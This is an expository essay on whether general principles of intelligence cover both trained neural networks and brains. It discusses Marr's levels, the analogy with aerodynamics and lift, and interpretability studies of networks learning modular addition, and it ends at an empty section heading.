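# Are there general principles of intelligence that explain both trained neural networks and brains?

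## What is being asked, and what would count as a general principle?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and nearly all current artificial intelligence uses them. Engineers took the basic design from the brain: many simple units that pass signals to one another through connections whose strengths change with experience. Brains and artificial networks can both recognise faces and follow speech, and nobody can yet fully explain how either does it. Some researchers in neuroscience, physics and machine learning hope for a theory that would cover both. They are looking for general principles, meaning compact statements that hold across many intelligent systems and predict facts about systems not used to find them. Other researchers doubt that such principles exist, and expect to understand each system only by working through its parts.

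### How training builds an artificial network

An artificial neuron holds a single number, its activation. The program works this number out from the neurons in the layer before. It multiplies each of their activations by a weight, which is the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and then adds one more number, the bias. A simple rule finishes the job. In a version that Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain for beginners, a negative total becomes zero and a positive total stays as it is:

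$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $j$, and $b_i$ is the bias. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The activations of the last layer are the network's answer.

Before training, the weights are random and the answers are useless. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) uses the squared difference between the output and the right answer. For every weight and bias, the program then calculates how the loss would change if that number went up slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves each number a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss, then repeats the whole procedure. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026),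 in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the step as

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

For example, a neuron in training might have inputs of 0.5 and 0.8, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. Its output is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the loss is the squared error, (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The slopes of the loss are −0.5 and −0.8 for the two weights and −1 for the bias, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the weights to 2.05 and −0.92 and the bias to 0.4. The output rises to 0.689 and the loss drops to about 0.097. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step many times, with billions of weights.

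Nobody decides during this procedure what a given neuron should detect. Donner and colleagues draw a cartoon network with neurons labelled "fur" and "claw", but warn that real networks have no such labels. Real networks find patterns in data, and people recognise some of those patterns as features afterwards. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the same point in an April 2025 essay by comparing generative AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets the customer leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

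Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in such a network, and that the equation that drives the learning is known exactly. The common label "black box" is therefore slightly misleading. But the numbers in a network interact in so many ways that researchers cannot tell from the equation alone what the finished network is doing. They have to discover that, much as they would with an organism.

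### Signals in the brain

Neurons in a brain send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes. Spikes are much alike, so researchers commonly measure a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. By trying many stimuli, an experimenter can find the one that makes a given neuron fire fastest. *Spaces in the Brain* explains that the neuron responds more strongly the closer a stimulus is to this one. Researchers can also treat the firing rates of many neurons as a single point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something in the input or the world, whether the pattern is a list of firing rates in a brain or a list of activations in an artificial network.

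The usual comparison pairs activation with firing rate, and weight with the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. This comparison is rough, partly because a firing rate leaves out the exact timing of the spikes, which may carry information of its own. Learning also differs. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) notes that biological learning runs on timescales from the seconds a sense takes to adapt to a stimulus to the millennia of evolution, whereas a language model has one long training phase and then runs with its weights fixed. No neuroscientist can write down the brain's learning rule or record all of its synapses. *Thinking about the brain* (Bialek, 2002) remarks that nearly every relevant component of the brain is replaced within weeks, though memories last far longer.

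### Marr's three levels

If the parts change while the function stays the same, a list of parts cannot be the whole explanation. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to say what else an explanation needs. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguished four levels of description. Marr later settled on the three that most people in the field still use: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation.

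Marr's example was the cash register. At the level of the problem, a register adds, and Marr thought we should also be able to explain why it adds rather than multiplies. His explanation starts from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. Together these conditions pick out addition, which we can work out without opening the machine.

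The algorithm is a separate matter. A register might store numbers in decimal and carry digits from right to left, or it might use binary, and each way of writing numbers makes some operations easy and others awkward. The implementation is also separate, since a child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure that a register runs on transistors.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A principle shared by brains and computers is unlikely to be about the hardware, since brains are made of living cells and computers of silicon, but it could well concern the problem. Whether it could concern the algorithm is less clear, because some algorithms suit some materials better. Marr observed that connections are easier to add in a brain, where they grow in three dimensions, than on a chip, where they mostly lie flat. A brain and a computer might therefore solve the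 same problem in quite different ways.

The three-level scheme is harder to apply to minds than to cash registers. We know what a cash register is for, but we can only guess what problem a patch of cortex solves. The scheme also describes a device as it is now and leaves out how it came to be that way, which may be the most informative thing about a trained network.

### Two research strategies

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system operates by studying its parts and their connections. In neuroscience, this involves recording from cells and tracing their wiring. For trained networks, it is called mechanistic interpretability, and researchers look for features (properties of the input that a network encodes) and circuits (connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation). This approach has the advantage of studying the actual system without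 having to assume that it is simple. It can also settle particular questions that a general law would leave open, such as whether a given model has a circuit for a given task. Simon and colleagues, who favour general theory, concede that their own approach is too low-level to explain by itself what a network's contents mean. They also describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Another limitation is that a circuit found in one network may not appear in another.

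The other strategy deliberately ignores most of the detail. Physicists do this with gases, whose temperature and pressure obey simple laws even though there are far too many molecules to track. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* (Huang, 2024) suggests that brains and deep networks may be similar, in that most of their details can vary without much effect on large-scale behaviour, while a few matter a great deal. In the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Blake Richards goes further, arguing that any intelligent system must obey certain general principles because all such systems face the same problems of control, representation and credit assignment (working out which connections to change after an error). He compares these principles to the aerodynamics that birds and aeroplanes share; Marr had earlier made a similar comparison with bird flight.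 Another contributor, Yulia Sandamirskaya, writes that trained networks do not learn, represent or reason the way people do.

Bialek's lectures present the most attractive version of the hope that general principles exist. He starts from a physicist's conviction that striking phenomena ought to have deep explanations, and he takes as a clue that, in several tasks, perception is about as reliable as the noise in the incoming signal allows. Perhaps, then, the brain's circuits are close to the best possible, and one could derive their form by asking what the best circuits would be. He also considers the possibility that no large-scale theory exists and that the only answer is an exhaustive account of all the molecules and cells involved. He dismisses this with a joke, "This is too horrible to discuss," and gives no further argument against it there.

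Huang, also a physicist, does discuss whether a general principle exists. Classical mechanics follows from the principle of least action, which can be written in one line. Huang is not sure that anything comparable exists for artificial networks or for the brain, and calls a unified framework for neural computation "very challenging and even impossible". He also accepts that natural and artificial intelligence may follow different principles. He still recommends simplified mathematical models, which can explain a particular phenomenon whether or not there is a general principle behind them.

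Many researchers use both strategies. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their hoped-for theory to physics, and they expect work in each to raise research problems for the other.

### Three kinds of candidate principle

Some proposed general principles are optimality explanations, which describe what the best solution to a problem must look like. Researchers specify the problem and the limits, such as noise or a shortage of energy, work out the best solution, and check whether the real system resembles it. The explanation does not depend on how the system reached that solution, so evolution and gradient descent could both have led to it.

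Others concern how learning proceeds. Simon and colleagues hope for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network. Such a theory could be correct for every network trained by gradient descent and still not apply to brains, if brains learn by some other rule.

A third group concerns what learned systems have in common after learning. Convergence means that separately formed systems end up with similar representations, which would be worth knowing even without an explanation. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a strong form of this idea, in which all such systems arrive at the same representational structure, often because they capture the same statistics of the world. It argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict this strong form.

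One kind of principle can hold without another, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. For example, two networks with the same learning rule may develop different representations because they saw different data, and two systems may share a representation that is far from optimal.

### Four tests

A general principle should be compact. A full list of a network's weights is enough to predict everything the network will do, but it is too detailed to be a principle, just as a map as large as the country is too detailed to be useful. Simon and colleagues make this comparison when setting out what their theory should leave out. Compactness is not enough, though. "Every intelligent system must solve credit assignment" is short and probably true, but it names a problem without describing the solution.

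A general principle should also hold beyond the cases it was drawn from. Bialek himself worried that optimisation might explain one task here and another there, and leave "a list of unrelated examples". A principle need not hold everywhere, since the laws of physics also fail outside certain limits, but those limits should be part of the statement. The obvious place to test principles from machine learning is the brain, and *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) urges neuroscientists to treat them as conjectures to check there. But the brain may not count as a new case if the network was modelled on it. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists several ideas that deep learning took from neuroscience, and adds that convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, drew on the mammalian visual system. When such a network resembles visual cortex, that is partly because engineers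 based its design on the visual system.

The third requirement is that a principle predict something measurable in advance. Bialek gives an example from vision in the dark. In the early 1940s, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne showed people very dim flashes. The number of photons in such a flash varies at random, so if a person needs at least $K$ photons to see it, the chance of seeing it rises with brightness along a curve whose shape depends on $K$. The measured curves fit a $K$ of 5 to 7. Those few photons are spread over so many receptor cells that hardly any cell catches more than one, so a single cell must respond reliably to a single photon. Many years later, direct measurements showed that the cells do respond, first in horseshoe crabs and later in toads and monkeys.

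Finally, it must have been possible for evidence to refute the candidate principle. The photon argument met this test, since the recordings might have shown that cells ignored single photons. Many claims about brains and networks are much harder to refute. Sandamirskaya notes that networks trained by the standard method can fit any function, so a network adjusted until it reproduces brain recordings is weak evidence that the network and the brain work alike. The match would be stronger evidence if the network had been trained for some other purpose and had never received the recordings. Optimality explanations have a similar weakness, because a theorist who can choose the problem after seeing the answer can make almost anything look optimal.

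Seeing in the dark does well on prediction and risk but poorly on reach, because the result covers only one sense under one condition. Bialek wanted a general principle that would specify what the brain does well. The opposite view, that no compact principles exist, is hard to test because the failure of one candidate is weak evidence about the next. A long run of candidates that worked on the systems they came from but failed on new ones would support this view. A single candidate that passed all four tests would refute it, even if that candidate covered only a small part of intelligence.

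## What does the comparison with aerodynamics show?

Aerodynamics passes all four tests. Its main formulas are short, apply to both birds and aeroplanes, and predict forces before anyone has measured them, and wind tunnel experiments could prove them wrong. People who hope for a general theory of intelligence often use flight to explain what they are looking for, while others use it to argue that AI can ignore the brain.

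### From feathers to a theory of thinking

The comparison goes back at least to 1961. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow wrote that a wing would baffle anyone who did not know that birds fly. They could describe the feathers, the powerful muscles and the light, strong build without knowing what the wing was for. Barlow suspected that research on the senses was in a similar position.

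Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that neurons alone can no more explain perception than feathers alone can explain how birds fly: "It just cannot be done." His example was a type of cell in the retina that responds to a round patch of the visual field, where light in some parts excites the cell and light in other parts inhibits it. Marr accepted that we could work out how the cell behaves from its wiring. But he thought we would need some of the mathematics of image processing to explain why the patch is round and why its parts have the shapes they do.

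Marr was talking about the problem a system solves, which is the top of his three levels. He thought it inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations, because they use vision for such different purposes. A housefly steers with about five separate, inflexible visual systems, one of which makes it land when the view ahead expands fast enough. An "aerodynamics" of vision in Marr's sense might therefore be many theories, one for each problem.

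In *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2017) describes a broader search for the abstract mathematical principles that constrain intelligence in people and machines. He translates a problem that people face into mathematics, works out a good solution, and runs experiments to see whether people behave that way. For example, people overestimate the risk of plane crashes and shark attacks because dramatic cases come to mind easily. Griffiths argues that this can be a sensible use of a limited mind. Someone with time to imagine only a few outcomes before acting should favor the disastrous ones, since those most affect whether the action is worth taking. The same reasoning would apply to a computer with limited processing power.

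In a 2026 podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Griffiths whether the laws of thought form a list, like the laws of thermodynamics. Griffiths replied that they were "not quite codified like that", and offered as candidates the rules of logic and Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. Unlike the laws of aerodynamics, which a pigeon cannot break, these are rules for how a mind should reason, and Griffiths agrees that people often depart from them. If Bayes' rule constrains minds at all, it does so more weakly than aerodynamics constrains flight, because a mind that ignores it can still function but makes more mistakes.

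Simon and colleagues think that principles found in artificial networks might help to explain the brain, as aerodynamics improved our understanding of birds. In their account, engineers first developed aeroplanes by trial and error, with some inspiration from nature. This work helped to motivate aerodynamic theory, which then also led to better aircraft.

### Did the Wright brothers copy birds?

The opposite argument is that AI does not need to resemble a brain, just as aeroplanes do not need to flap their wings. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford object to making machines that can pass for human in conversation, and compare this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They grant that copying birds was reasonable when nobody knew which features mattered for flight, but argue that progress came once people stopped trying to imitate nature. Ford (2019) adds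 that the Wright brothers asked about lift, stability and turning rather than feathers and flapping.

This argument opposes imitation but does not rule out general principles. Hayes and Ford even say that we cannot expect to understand human cognition without first understanding the basic principles of cognition. Griffiths argues against ignoring brains altogether by pointing out that jets and birds both have to stay in the air, so what we learn about aerodynamics from a bird's wing is useful for building jets.

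The history of flight supports both sides in part. *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (Harvey, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal studied birds closely, and that the standard equation for lift first appeared in print in his book on bird flight. The Wrights' key invention was a way to control rolling. The pilot pulled on wires that twisted the wings, so one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. Birds do something similar, but it is unclear whether the Wrights got the idea from them. Wilbur implied that he got it from watching buzzards twist their wing tips, but the brothers disagreed about this.

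According to Smithsonian Magazine (2020), the Wright brothers confirmed the idea by watching vultures. Orville later compared learning to fly from a bird with learning magic from a magician, because once you know the trick, you notice things you missed before. By that account, birds were more useful for checking ideas than for supplying them. Brains might likewise be more useful to AI researchers for checking ideas.

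The Wrights also relied heavily on measurement. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, so in late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to two hundred model wings. They could not have worked out the best shape from the theory of the day. Later designers moved further from birds. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes how ailerons, hinged flaps on the wings, replaced wing twisting, which worked only on thin, flexible wings.

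### One formula for a pigeon and an airliner

In modern notation, the lift equation is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C$$

where $L$ is the lift in newtons, $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ is the speed, $S$ is the area of the wings, and $C$ is the lift coefficient. The coefficient is a plain number that depends mainly on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. In steady flight the lift roughly equals the weight, so we can work out $C$ from the other quantities. With typical round figures for a gliding pigeon and a large airliner at cruising height, the result is:

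| | Pigeon | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.4 kg | 300,000 kg |
| Weight | 3.9 N | 2.9 million N |
| Air density | 1.2 kg/m³ | 0.38 kg/m³ |
| Speed | 12 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Wing area | 0.06 m² | 525 m² |
| Lift coefficient $C$ | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The airliner weighs 750,000 times as much as the pigeon, but their coefficients differ by less than a factor of two. The formula also explains why airliners have to be fast. Each square metre of the airliner's wing supports about 5,600 newtons, about 86 times the pigeon's 65. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so in the same air and with the same $C$, the airliner would have to fly about 9.3 times (the square root of 86) as fast as the pigeon. That is 111 metres per second, or 400 kilometres per hour. Real airliners can take off more slowly because they extend flaps that raise $C$.

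But we chose $C$ to make the lift match the weight, so the formula had to fit. Used this way, it only defines $C$. We can test the formula by measuring $C$ on one wing and using it to predict that wing's lift at another speed, or the lift of a larger wing with the same shape. Such predictions often work, which is why engineers can learn from small models.

### Where the formula runs out

The formula does not supply the value of $C$. Engineers can now calculate it for many wings, but the Wrights had to measure it, and a value measured in one kind of flow may be wrong in another. The kind of flow depends largely on the Reynolds number,

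$$Re = \frac{\rho\, v\, c}{\mu}$$

where $c$ is the width of the wing from front to back and $\mu$ is the viscosity of the air, or how sticky it is. When the number is low, stickiness has a large effect on how the air moves. The Reynolds number is roughly 100 for a fruit fly's wing, 80,000 for the pigeon's and 50 million for the airliner's.

Early designers ran into trouble because of this. Until near the end of the First World War, according to Invention & Technology, nearly all aircraft had wings that were thin and hollow underneath, like a bird's. These wings had no room for a strong internal beam, so they needed external struts and wires, which added drag. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) describes tests at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in which thicker wings, with more of their curve towards the front, gave better lift. Thin wings do well at low Reynolds numbers, and the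 Wrights had tested models a few centimetres wide in a wind tunnel, at about the speed a pigeon flies. Their measurements were good, but the conditions were closer to a bird's than to a full-sized aeroplane's.

The formula is harder to apply to insects because its simple use assumes that air flows steadily over the wing, whereas an insect's wing keeps reversing direction. Harvey and colleagues describe two effects that help keep insects up. In 1973 the zoologist Torkel Weis-Fogh proposed that some insects gain lift by clapping their wings together and flinging them apart. In the 1990s Charles Ellington and colleagues studied hawkmoths and a mechanical flapper, and found that a swirl of air forms along the front edge of the wing and adds lift. A coefficient measured on a still wing in a steady wind does not include either effect.

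It took a long time to work out how animals fly, even with aerodynamics available. As Stewart (1996) describes in *The Mystery of Flight*, the zoologist Geoff Spedding was using helium-filled soap bubbles in the early 1980s to make the air around a flying bird visible. Research on animals has also found its own regularities. Harvey and colleagues report that for many cruising animals, both swimmers and flyers, stroke frequency times stroke size, divided by forward speed, is roughly the same number.

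The Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids describe the airflow around both insects and aeroplanes. They are short, like the lift formula, and cover far more cases, but solving them for a flapping wing takes a great deal of computing. The lift formula is easy to use because it ignores most of what the air is doing, and it fails when the ignored details matter. A theory of intelligence might face the same trade-off between one set of equations that covers everything but is hard to use and several easier formulas that each cover a limited range.

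### Three ways in which intelligence differs from flight

Everyone can agree on whether a machine is flying, but not on whether it is intelligent, and intelligence may not be a single problem. In *The Geometry of Consciousness* (Webb and Miolane, 2026), the mathematician Nina Miolane defines intelligence as the capacity to perceive an environment and act so as to maximise the chances of success at a given task. This definition is clear enough, but someone still has to choose the task. Flight has a milder version of this difficulty, because an animal rarely wants only to stay in the air. Harvey and colleagues mention that hawks swooping up to a perch follow the path that minimises the distance from the perch at which their wings stall, a goal few people would have guessed.

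Aerodynamics also had a foundation in physics. The Navier–Stokes equations date from the first half of the nineteenth century, long before the first powered flight in 1903. In an interview with VentureBeat, the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected to comparing AI with earlier engineering because, he argued, past engineers built on natural science they already understood, while large language models have no such basis. The lack of a foundation is a more serious problem for theories of the brain than for theories of artificial networks, which can at least start from the exact equation for gradient descent. As with the equations for air, the difficulty is working out what follows from it.

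The third difference seems to me the most important, but it should be stated without overclaiming.

Engineers in the 1930s described a family of wing sections with three numbers, for how curved the section is, where the curve is greatest, and how thick it is. A large network has billions of weights. A gas can have a simple theory despite its huge number of molecules, but those molecules are interchangeable, whereas the weights of a trained network hold what it has absorbed from a vast amount of data. Simon and colleagues remark that deep learning exists because it is so hard to write down functions such as one that tells cats from dogs using the brightness of pixels. They accept that their theory will need to explain the structure of data as well as learning. Even then, just as aerodynamics explains how an airliner stays up without predicting who is on board, the theory might explain how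 a network stores facts without predicting which facts it stores.

### Planets and steam engines

Miolane prefers a comparison with astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and its year lasts $5.2^{1.5}$, or about 11.9, Earth years. Kepler could not correctly explain these patterns. Isaac Newton later derived them from his laws of motion and gravitation, which also covered moons and comets. Miolane thinks neuroscience is at Kepler's stage. Researchers have found that the joint activity of certain neurons traces a doughnut shape, both in rodents and in artificial networks trained to track their position, and her laboratory is looking for equations that explain why. Simon and colleagues also list Kepler's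 laws as a counterpart to the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

A less encouraging example from astronomy is the simple numerical rule for the distances of the planets that Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised in the eighteenth century. The rule predicted that the next planet beyond Saturn would be 19.6 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is at 19.2. But it predicted 38.8 for the planet after that, and Neptune is at about 30. No one ever derived the rule from anything deeper, and most astronomers came to regard it as largely a coincidence. A striking pattern may therefore make one successful prediction and still not lead to a deeper principle.

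Steam engines are a better match for AI in one respect, because they came before the science that explains them. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made this point in 2017 in reply to a speaker who had compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun also gave the telescope and the aeroplane as examples. The aeroplane is a doubtful one, given how much fluid physics already existed. But steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Sadi Carnot published his theory of them in 1824. They are also a counterexample to Gilbert's claim about earlier engineering.

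Carnot showed that there is a limit to how much of its heat any engine can turn into work, and that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. In modern terms, the largest possible fraction is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and surroundings at 20 °C (293 kelvin) can convert at most 21 per cent of the heat, whatever its design. This is an attractive model for a theory of intelligence, because it is a limit that no amount of clever engineering can get around.

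A horse can pull a load, as a steam engine can, but Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines does not apply to the horse, because muscles do not work by turning heat into motion. The wider laws of thermodynamics, which grew partly out of Carnot's work, cover both the horse and the engine. Similarly, a principle that covered both brains and artificial networks might have to be more abstract than any law of gradient descent.

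### Possible is not the same as real

The comparison with flight refutes one argument against general principles, that brains and computers are too different to share any. Pigeons and airliners differ in materials, size, propulsion and origin, yet the same short formula describes the lift of both. General principles of intelligence are therefore possible, but the success of aerodynamics does not show that they exist, because it is evidence only about how air behaves.

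A comparison with medicine would lead to different expectations. Vaccines, insulin and hip replacements all protect or restore health, but no short formula covers them all. Neither comparison shows whether intelligence is more like flight or health. To find out, researchers have to study brains and networks themselves and look for a counterpart to the lift coefficient, a quantity they can measure in one system and use to predict how another will behave.

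## How much has been learned by taking artificial networks apart?

Researchers can record everything inside an artificial network. They can also change any weight and run the network again on the same input to see what difference the change made, which nobody can do with a brain. The best argument for reverse engineering artificial networks is that researchers can directly test a guess about how one works and find out if it is wrong. The most complete success so far involves a very small network that does a very narrow task.

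### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with their answers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 is larger than 4.

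Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the trained network places the numbers on circles. The numbers 0 to 112 might go round one circle once and another fourteen times. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, whose frequency, $k$, is the number of times the numbers go round. Addition then becomes rotation, because turning through the angle for $a$ and then the angle for $b$ ends at the position for $a + b$. Sums above 112 wrap around automatically.

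The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, so it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ is the angle for $a$ and $\beta$ is the angle for $b$, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The network scores every possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for each of its frequencies $k$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ is the angle between one number and the next. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. The network adds up the cosines for each answer and outputs the answer with the highest total.

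The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 3 + 5 = 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of the number 1. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

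| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.6, because its wave is low where the first is still high. A single slow wave would be nearly useless modulo 113, since it would give the right answer a score of 1 and the next number 0.998. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give the right answer a total of 5 and the next number about −2.

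### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network really depends on these waves. In 433 of its 512 neurons, the activation closely follows a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the deleted part seems to have been mostly noise.

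The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking. Networks trained on this task quickly memorise the training examples but fail on new ones until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, they suddenly succeed on nearly all of them. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could watch the circuit form. It began to grow after about 1,400 passes and kept growing for another 8,000 without any visible improvement in the test results. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers.

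*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as a competition in which weight decay favours whichever circuit does the task with smaller weights. This explanation predicts that a network that has learned to add will go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, because memorising a short list takes only small weights. They ran the experiment and saw this happen.

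Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measurements applied only to this task, and that they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. A large language model has far more circuits and much harder problems to solve, and even for ordinary sums it may use a mix of rough methods.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers named the method above the "clock". It requires multiplying one input by another, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input influences the others. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network that added modulo 59 with its attention held constant had learned a different method.

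The "pizza" method averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle. Modulo 7, the average of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. Doubling that angle gives 8, which is 1. The method has trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average falls close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. For 3 and 5 the average is 0.62 of the way out to the rim. The numbers 2 and 6 also add up to 1, but their average is only 0.22 of the way out. The score for each answer is therefore the clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

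$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores for each of the network's three main circles, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with all three, whose weak spots fall on different pairs. Some other networks used neither method.

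Even here, part of the explanation was missing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling step by listing the neurons' outputs for every possible input, but had not explained how the neurons perform it.

Because networks can learn either of two methods, taking one network apart does not necessarily show how they all work. Zhong and colleagues kept the task and the data the same and found that a modest change of design changed the algorithm. But whether the two algorithms count as different depends on how closely one looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are rough versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7 is 23.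 In both kinds of network, each group of neurons that share a frequency favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the right answer is the one that all the sets have in common.

### Why training produces waves

Nanda and colleagues found the waves but didn't explain why training should produce them, given that many other settings of the weights would also give correct sums. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) gave an explanation based on optimality. They considered the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the hardest example. Larger weights can always widen this gap, so they asked which network has the widest gap for weights of a given overall size.

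The example modulo 7 shows why using waves of many frequencies helps. Suppose a network divides a fixed total strength equally among its waves. The margin is 0.38 with one wave and 0.80 with two. Modulo 7 there are only three distinct frequencies, and when the network uses all three, every wrong answer gets the same score and the margin rises to 1.17.

Morwani and colleagues proved that this is the best possible arrangement for a simple network with one layer of neurons that square their inputs, provided the layer is wide enough. In every such network with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer also used a single frequency, but the network as a whole used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. The theorem explains why there are waves but not how many a realistic network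 will use, because it assumes complete data and very weak pressure towards small weights, whereas the transformer was trained on 30 per cent of the data with strong weight decay.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, started from the training process instead. They studied two-layer networks whose weights begin close to zero, so that at first no neuron has much effect on the output. Each neuron grows at a rate that depends on its utility,

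$$\mathcal{U}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\, r(x)\rangle\big]$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's output for the input $x$, $r(x)$ is the error that remains, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over all inputs. Utility is high when the neuron's output resembles the error it could help to correct. A small neuron turns towards a useful direction quickly but grows slowly. When one finally becomes large enough to matter, the loss drops, the remaining error changes, and the race begins again. For modular addition, the theory predicts that the network picks up the waves in order, starting with the one most strongly present in the code for the input numbers.

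More recent work studies groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. Modular addition is the simplest case. Every group has its own counterpart to waves. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives how networks acquire these counterparts, most important first, while learning to combine a sequence of operations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training leads each neuron to settle on a single wave-like component, and that the network's random starting values determine which one. The errors of the individual neurons then cancel, and the right answer gets the highest score.

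Reverse engineering might contribute to general principles in this way. Researchers took one network apart and found a strange pattern, and theorists then showed why training produces it, including in networks that nobody had examined. The theory is compact and makes testable predictions. But it covers tasks with an exact mathematical symmetry, mostly in networks with two layers, and nobody knows of a comparable symmetry in English.

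### More features than neurons

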